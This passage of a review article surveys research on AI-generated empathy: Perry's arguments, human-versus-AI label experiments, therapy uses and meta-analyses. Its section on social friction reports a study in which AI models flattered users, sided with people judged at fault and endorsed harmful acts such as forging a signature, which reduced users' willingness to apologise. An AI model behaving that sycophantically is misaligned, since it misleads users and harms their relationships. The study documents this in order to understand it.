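Much of this is compatible with Perry's premises, because she compares AI empathy with human empathy at its best, while Inzlicht and colleagues compare it with the empathy people actually get, which may come from someone biased or exhausted. A man who cannot sleep after a divorce, for example, may get relief from a chatbot at three in the morning and still value a friend's call more. The comparison with fiction does less to support Inzlicht and colleagues' case, since viewers do not expect a television character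 to care about them.

The disagreement is sharper over impartiality and tirelessness. Inzlicht and colleagues count both as strengths of AI, while Perry thinks they are why its empathy conveys nothing about the recipient. Citing her article, Inzlicht and colleagues accept that people may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them, and they call this an open empirical question. They also worry that people who get used to inexhaustible empathy will find human empathy disappointing, or will let AI empathize for them and lose the ability to do it themselves.

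A few months later, Perry and nine coauthors published a letter, *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), on the question that Inzlicht and colleagues had set aside. Three of the coauthors, Halpern, Montemayor and Fairweather, had argued in 2022 that empathic AI in health care faces obstacles in principle. The question matters most for a recipient who never learns that the comfort came from an AI. That person has lost nothing if only the experience of being comforted counts, but is missing something if it also matters that someone really cares. Experiments that change only whether a response is labeled as human or AI cannot settle this, because they measure the recipient's experience.

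The two sides have since moved closer. Inzlicht and Perry both coauthored *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review of 23 studies, with Ong, Goldenberg and others. They conclude that people rate AI's language as more empathic than human writing, but rate a text as less empathic when they think AI wrote it. People also still prefer human empathy, even when they have to wait for it or have rated AI's empathy higher.

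According to APS Observer's *Teaching*, the review's possible explanations include a general mistrust of machines and a sense that AI is being deceptive when it claims to care. Mistrust of machines is unrelated to the effort empathy takes, and it might fade as people get used to the technology. Most of the 23 studies were short, so they provide little evidence about whether it would. The version of the paradox in Perry's current Berkman Klein Center profile is milder than the one in her 2023 article: people may find AI empathy supportive but value it less when they believe it came from AI.

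### When therapy needs a person

Perry applied the argument to psychotherapy in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024), written with Rubin, Arnon and colleagues. They expect AI to match or surpass people at recognizing emotions. But they write that AI, "at least in its current form", does not share feelings or care, so human therapists will be harder to replace where patients need affective or motivational empathy. This wording leaves open the possibility that future AI could share feelings or care, which the title of the 2023 article ruled out.

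They place patients on two separate scales, one for how much they want practical tools and one for how much they want human connection. A chatbot might work well for someone who wants exercises for a fear of flying, but probably not for someone who wants to feel that at least one person cares whether they get through the week. Many patients want both, and some misjudge what they need. A patient may ask for coping skills but be able to learn them only from a therapist they have come to trust. Needs can also change during treatment.

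Rubin and colleagues are most cautious about crisis helplines. People call helplines mainly to have someone to talk to, and the researchers fear that a service staffed only by bots could leave repeat callers worse off. They also warn that some users become too dependent on AI tools.

Rubin and colleagues cite mixed evidence. Treatment tends to go better when patients see their therapist as empathic, but patients who are improving may also think more highly of their therapists. In one online program with a human guide, patients' relationship with the program predicted how much their symptoms eased, while their relationship with the therapist was associated with whether they stuck with the treatment. This suggests that software can relieve symptoms and that a person helps keep patients in treatment, a different division of work from the one in the two scales. In another study, users rated their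 bond with a therapeutic bot about as highly as patients rate theirs with an in-person therapist. Rubin and colleagues describe most of their proposal as theoretical.

They still give AI a substantial role and favor partnerships between therapists and AI. They think AI could teach patients about their condition, carry out intake and evaluation, and in some cases deliver a whole treatment. It might also help therapists understand their patients better and avoid burnout.

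### Empathy as a prediction

In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry starts from the finding that people devalue empathic responses they believe AI has edited. She proposes that empathy from another person changes what the recipient expects of the relationship, including how close it will be and how committed the other person will remain, and that empathy does this less well when it takes little effort, is automated or is outsourced. In the abstract of her talk *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), she calls human empathy a "costly signal", meaning that people can believe it because it takes effort.

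An invented example shows how this could work. A woman whose father has died thinks there is a 50% chance that a new colleague would help her through the coming months. A long, thoughtful message takes an hour to write. Suppose that 60% of colleagues who would help send one, but only 20% of those who would not. If she receives such a message, the probability that he would help becomes:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

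Now suppose AI can write the message in seconds, and 60% of both groups send one. The same calculation gives 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. The message may be just as kind, but it gives her no evidence of what her colleague will do.

The 2023 argument was about effort as a sign, at the time, that the recipient matters. The prediction account adds that people care about this because they need to know whom they can count on. It also covers a case that AI's lack of feeling cannot explain. A friend who has AI polish a condolence note may be truly sad, but the recipient can no longer tell how much trouble the friend took.

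If patients devalue messages they think AI has edited, a therapist who uses AI to write more empathic replies may lose more from that reaction than they gain from the better wording. Using AI for exercises or intake is less risky, because patients do not look for signs of commitment in a questionnaire.

Chatbots that people use every day are a problem for Perry's account. A companion app will very probably answer tomorrow, more reliably than many friends, so it should count as a good source of future support. Perry could reply that the app's warmth adds no information about future support, because it would answer anyway, and that it cannot give practical help such as driving someone to the hospital. Brief contact with strangers is also hard for her account to explain. Someone who calls a helpline does not expect a lasting relationship with the volunteer, but may still want to talk to a human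 being. Perhaps people carry over reactions they learned in longer relationships, but that would need separate evidence.

### Social friction

Perry's most recent argument is that AI can harm people even when they enjoy what it tells them. Her commentary in *Science*, *In defense of social friction* (2026), accompanied a study of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Social friction is the disagreement and discomfort in dealing with other people. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. She argued that too much distorted feedback makes people worse at navigating the real social world.

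The study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Across general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

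The flattery can be hard to spot. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Cheng and her coauthors then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI-generated reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. The table shows how the sycophantic groups differed from the others.

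| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, source given as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% better. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

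In the experiment that varied the stated source, participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they thought it came from AI, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much. The tendency to discount support from AI, which Perry described earlier, therefore offers little protection against AI's influence.

The study shows that flattery affects people's intentions immediately after one conversation, but it did not test whether people lose social skills over months or years, which is Perry's larger worry. The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three settings. Because the researchers had no neutral condition, some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. The models tested included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, so current rates of flattery may differ.

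Perry's 2021 experiments with Israelashvili lend some support to the idea that people learn from friction, since feedback made observers more accurate. This link is an inference, and the observers received accurate information without any conflict. Friction may therefore teach people because it corrects them, and the discomfort may be a side effect.

The critical replies in Cheng's experiments also came from AI, and they left people more willing to apologize than the flattering ones did. A chatbot that disagrees with its users could therefore provide some of the correction Perry has in mind, but not all of it, because a user can leave a chatbot far more easily than a sister. Her argument is strongest against sycophantic AI and against using any AI as a substitute for other people.

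Some researchers who praised empathic AI agree with her on this subject. Inzlicht and colleagues warned in 2024 that unconditional empathy could encourage selfish or harmful behavior. *Against Frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026), co-written by two of the same researchers, argues that removing effort from work and relationships also removes struggles that help people grow.

Daryl Cameron, who co-wrote *In praise of empathic AI*, is Perry's co-editor on *Empathy and Artificial Intelligence* (Cambridge University Press, 2026). The book brings together psychologists, philosophers and engineers, and includes a chapter by Landes and Everett, *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*. The Social Science Research Council lists the book under 2026, but Perry's Berkman Klein profile still describes it as forthcoming.

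## Experiments on empathy said to come from humans or AI

Researchers test Perry's claim that people value empathy less when it comes from AI by giving everyone the same kind of reply but telling some people that a human wrote it and others that AI did. The gap between the two groups' ratings is the label effect. Perry and her colleagues have found it repeatedly, but in other experiments it was weak, or too small to outweigh the advantage of AI's wording.

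### The same kind of reply under two labels

Perry's main evidence is nine studies with 6,282 participants, which she published with Rubin, Li and colleagues as *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). AI wrote the replies that participants rated, including those they believed came from a person.

Zhao (2025) describes one of the nine studies in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. The researchers told some of the 725 participants that their partner was an AI and told the rest that it was another participant. Each person described a recent emotional experience and then waited 60 seconds, supposedly while the partner composed a response. Everyone then read a reply from GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to address that person's experience and express understanding, shared feeling and care.

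People who thought a human had written the reply found it more empathic than people who thought AI had written it (d = 0.34). The groups' average ratings differed by about a third of a standard deviation, conventionally between a small and a medium effect. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, the one who believed a human wrote the reply would give the higher rating about 60% of the time, and the one who believed AI wrote it about 40% of the time. If the label made no difference, each figure would be 50%.

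Across the studies, people also found human-labeled replies more supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. Rubin and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the length of the replies, the delay before them and the language model. These checks matter because people might doubt that a person wrote a long reply that arrived within a minute, and they might dislike a single model's style regardless of the label.

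Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated Study 1a as a class project in December 2025. She recruited 348 people and analyzed data from 272, after excluding 66 for failing an attention check and 10 for other reasons.

| | Original Study 1a | Stanford replication |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 725 | 272 |
| Model | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Typical age | 28 (mean) | 46.5 (median) |
| Label effect on empathy (d) | 0.34 | 0.47 |
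| Label effect on shared warmth, energy and trust (d) | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The replication found the effect again with a different model, an older sample and a researcher outside the original team. The effect on empathy was larger this time, but that does not show that the label has come to matter more. With a sample of this size, the plausible range is about 0.2 to 0.7, which easily includes the original result. Both groups liked what they read, with average ratings in Zhao's main test of 9.15 out of 10 with the human label and 8.46 with the AI label.

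### Understanding, sharing and caring

If people discount AI because it cannot feel or care, a human or AI label should matter less for a reply that only shows understanding. Rubin and colleagues tested this by prompting the model to emphasize one component of empathy at a time. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people rated replies that emphasized cognitive empathy almost the same under either label, but rated replies that emphasized affective or motivational empathy higher when they thought a human had written them.

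This result best fits Perry's explanation, because a general mistrust of machines would presumably lower ratings of all three kinds of reply. Zhao found a similar pattern when participants rated each component of a single reply. The label significantly affected ratings of affective and motivational empathy but not cognitive empathy. The effect on cognitive empathy was close to significance, however (p = .078), so labeling a reply as AI may slightly lower those ratings too.

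Some participants who thought they had a human partner suspected, without being prompted, that the partner had used AI. In the original studies, the more AI help people suspected, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply. Zhao found a trend in the same direction, but it was not significant (p = .28). She suggests that her sample may have been too small, or that people may now mind less when others get help from AI. The sample size is enough to explain the result, because showing that suspicion matters under one label and not the other takes many more participants than detecting the label effect.

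The original finding about suspicion is also weaker than the finding about labels, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but participants formed their own suspicions. Some may have suspected that AI helped write a reply because they found it hollow. In Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Perry worries that messages will stop seeming sincere once people assume that AI writes all of them. But help from AI can improve a message. APS describes a study of a mental health platform in which raters often found messages that peer supporters wrote with AI suggestions more empathic than messages people wrote alone.

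### Better wording against a worse label

AI wrote all the replies that participants rated in Perry's nine studies, so the studies cannot show whether people or AI write better ones. Many other experiments have compared the two. *AI-Generated Empathy*, the 2026 review that Perry co-wrote, pooled their results. Its estimate, as reported in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), is a Hedges' g of 0.54 in AI's favor. Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. All 19 effect sizes behind the estimate favored AI. A separate meta-analysis of health care, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), found an advantage for at least one chatbot in 13 of 15 comparisons, and the two exceptions both involved dermatologists.

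The 0.54 is the effect of who actually wrote the words, while the 0.34 from Study 1a is the effect of who readers think wrote them. Because the two effects work in opposite directions, an AI reply could still be rated higher than a human one when both are honestly labeled. Subtracting one figure from the other would put AI about 0.2 standard deviations ahead, but this is a rough guess because the figures come from different people and different rating scales.

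In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) measured both effects in the same experiments. The 556 participants read about someone else's good or bad experience and compared a human reply with one from GPT-4. In two of the four experiments, half the participants knew which reply was from GPT-4.

When the human writers were people selected for their empathic replies, judges who did not know the source rated AI's replies 0.65 points more compassionate on a five-point scale. Among judges who knew the source, the difference was 0.27. When the human writers were trained crisis responders, AI's lead was 0.83 without labels and 0.38 with them. This result is sometimes contrasted with Perry's, but it also shows an effect of labels, which removed more than half of AI's advantage in both experiments.

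Outside judges have less at stake than the person in trouble. They don't need the writer to feel sorry, so they may give more weight to the wording. Ovsyannikova and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to recipients. They also describe an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which recipients rated the replies. AI's advantage disappeared in that experiment, as people felt equally heard by AI and human replies when these were correctly labeled.

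### An experiment without a significant label effect

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) challenges Perry's finding most directly. The researchers used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible breakup, half written by people and half by GPT-4, all chosen because earlier readers had thought they sounded human. Each participant rated five pieces for overall quality and for the three components of empathy. The researchers told some participants that people had written the advice, told others that AI had, and didn't tell a third group who had written it.

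In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect on any of the four measures. But participants rated the AI's advice higher for quality, cognitive empathy and motivational empathy, whoever they thought had written it.

But the label was easy to miss, and 288 of the 931 participants could not correctly recall what the instructions had said about authorship. The researchers excluded them, but those who remained may not have had the label much in mind as they read. The researchers also set a stricter threshold for significance, 1% instead of the usual 5%. On every measure, average ratings of both human and AI texts were lower with the AI label than with the human one, by 0.04 to 0.22 points on a five-point scale.

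In the second experiment, with 500 participants, they repeated the label on every page and added an icon of a person or a robot. This time the AI label significantly lowered ratings of overall quality (3.60 against 3.91) and emotional empathy (3.08 against 3.41). The results for motivational empathy (p = .012) and cognitive empathy (p = .04) were not significant at the strict threshold but would have been at the usual one.

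Festor and colleagues conclude that evidence for a bias against AI is limited, but their data fit at least as well with a real but modest label effect that depends on people noticing the label. A participant in Perry's studies who has just confided something and is waiting for an answer has much more reason to notice who is supposed to be writing it than someone rating advice to an imaginary friend. Festor and colleagues also measured each component with a single question, which is less precise than the several questions Rubin and colleagues used. They suggest that people may be getting used to AI.

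### What people choose and what they like

In part of their research, Rubin and colleagues let people choose between an immediate AI response and waiting for a human. Unlike a rating of a reply someone has already read, this choice depended on what people expected. Many chose to wait. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that they expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Those who chose AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

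Some people chose to wait for a human who would read their account but not reply. This supports Perry's view that the value of empathy comes from more than the words.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) examined both choices and ratings in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In their first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died. For each situation, they picked a card from one of two decks, truthfully marked "HUMAN" and "AI", and rated the response they got.

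In the fourth study, which was closer to real life, participants described six of their own experiences and chose whether they wanted a human or an AI to respond to each. Within about a day, they received up to two responses, one from each source they had chosen.

| Study | Participants | Writers of the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
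| 2 | 196 | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | Selected writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

In all four studies, people chose humans more often but rated AI's replies higher. Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox. The ratings are for empathy, except in Study 1, where they also cover feelings such as comfort.

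AI's lead was much smaller in the last two studies, probably in part because the human writers worked under different conditions or were more skilled. Each research assistant in the first two studies had to write 40 replies to invented misfortunes, which may have made their replies less warm. The writers in Study 3 were good at the task, and those in Study 4 each wrote to just one real person.

The preference for humans was not overwhelming either. In Study 4, 48% of participants chose a human for most of their experiences, 26% chose AI for most, and 26% split evenly. In the card studies, participants' curiosity about both decks may have pushed the percentages toward 50%.

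The ratings are also harder to interpret because participants saw only the kind of reply they had asked for. Someone might want a human for a bereavement and AI for a bad week at work, and then be pleased with the AI's answer partly because AI suited the occasion. The title of a later paper, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), suggests the same possibility. If so, AI's lead would be smaller among people who had no choice than among people who picked it.

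### Does effort explain the difference?

In her abstract for a May 2026 conference, Perry reports experiments that tested her idea about effort by varying how much effort the storyteller and the responder put in. The more human effort people perceived, the more empathy, trust and support they reported. She calls this relationship strong, but the abstract gives no figures.

Wenger and colleagues found something similar. In their second study, each extra point of perceived effort (on a five-point scale) was associated with an empathy rating about 1.0 point higher for a human reply, but only 0.6 higher for an AI reply. Effort seems to matter more when it comes from a person, as Perry would predict. But this is a correlation, and a reader who likes a message may assume its writer tried hard. Perry's experiments have the stronger design because the researchers varied effort themselves, although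 the effort people perceived, rather than the effort the researchers varied, predicted the responses.

Another of Wenger's results fits poorly with Perry's view. In all four studies, participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may have answered as if the AI were a person, or may not have stopped to think that empathy takes it no effort. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that readers may take a long message as a sign of effort.

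Perry's account is consistent with this if people judge effort both by how a message looks and by what they know about its writer. AI messages look effortful, but seem less so to people who consider that an AI wrote them. Her premise that AI empathy shows no effort would then hold only for readers who think about the source, and many of Wenger's participants apparently did not, even though they saw the label.

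### Beyond a single exchange

Almost all of this evidence comes from participants rating a single message once. APS Observer notes that many of the studies in the review also left out the role of culture, loneliness or well-being. The human in these experiments was usually a stranger, and participants in Study 1a presumably did not expect to hear from their partner again. The label effect still appeared. Brief contact already poses a difficulty for Perry's prediction account, and this result adds to it.

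AI may look better in a single exchange than it would over many. Gueorguieva and colleagues analyzed empathic replies and found that language models rely on a template. They restate the problem, validate the feeling, and then offer advice or information, with some encouragement along the way. The template fitted 83–90% of AI replies in the first sample and 40% of those by human writers. In a second sample, with newer models and comments from Reddit, it fitted 60–83% of AI replies and 6% of human ones. Someone who reads one such reply sees a good answer, but may begin to notice the formula after reading one every night for a year, although no experiment has yet tested this.

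Repeated contact could also make people more inclined to choose AI. In two short experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose AI over a human the next time. The researchers then worked with OpenAI on a month-long experiment that randomly assigned people to daily personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with an AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes substantial changes in preference after personal and open-ended conversations, even though the AI was not instructed to provide emotional support. The preference for humans in Perry's studies may therefore weaken as people use AI more. However, people might choose AI more often without feeling more cared for, since it is also quicker and easier to reach.

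Evidence on loneliness is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites one study in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger. In another, loneliness fell more among people who texted a randomly chosen peer every day than among those who texted an AI companion. The comparison was not quite equal, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. But meeting in person and remembering past conversations are part of what makes a friend different from a stranger, so we would learn little about friendship from an experiment that removed both.
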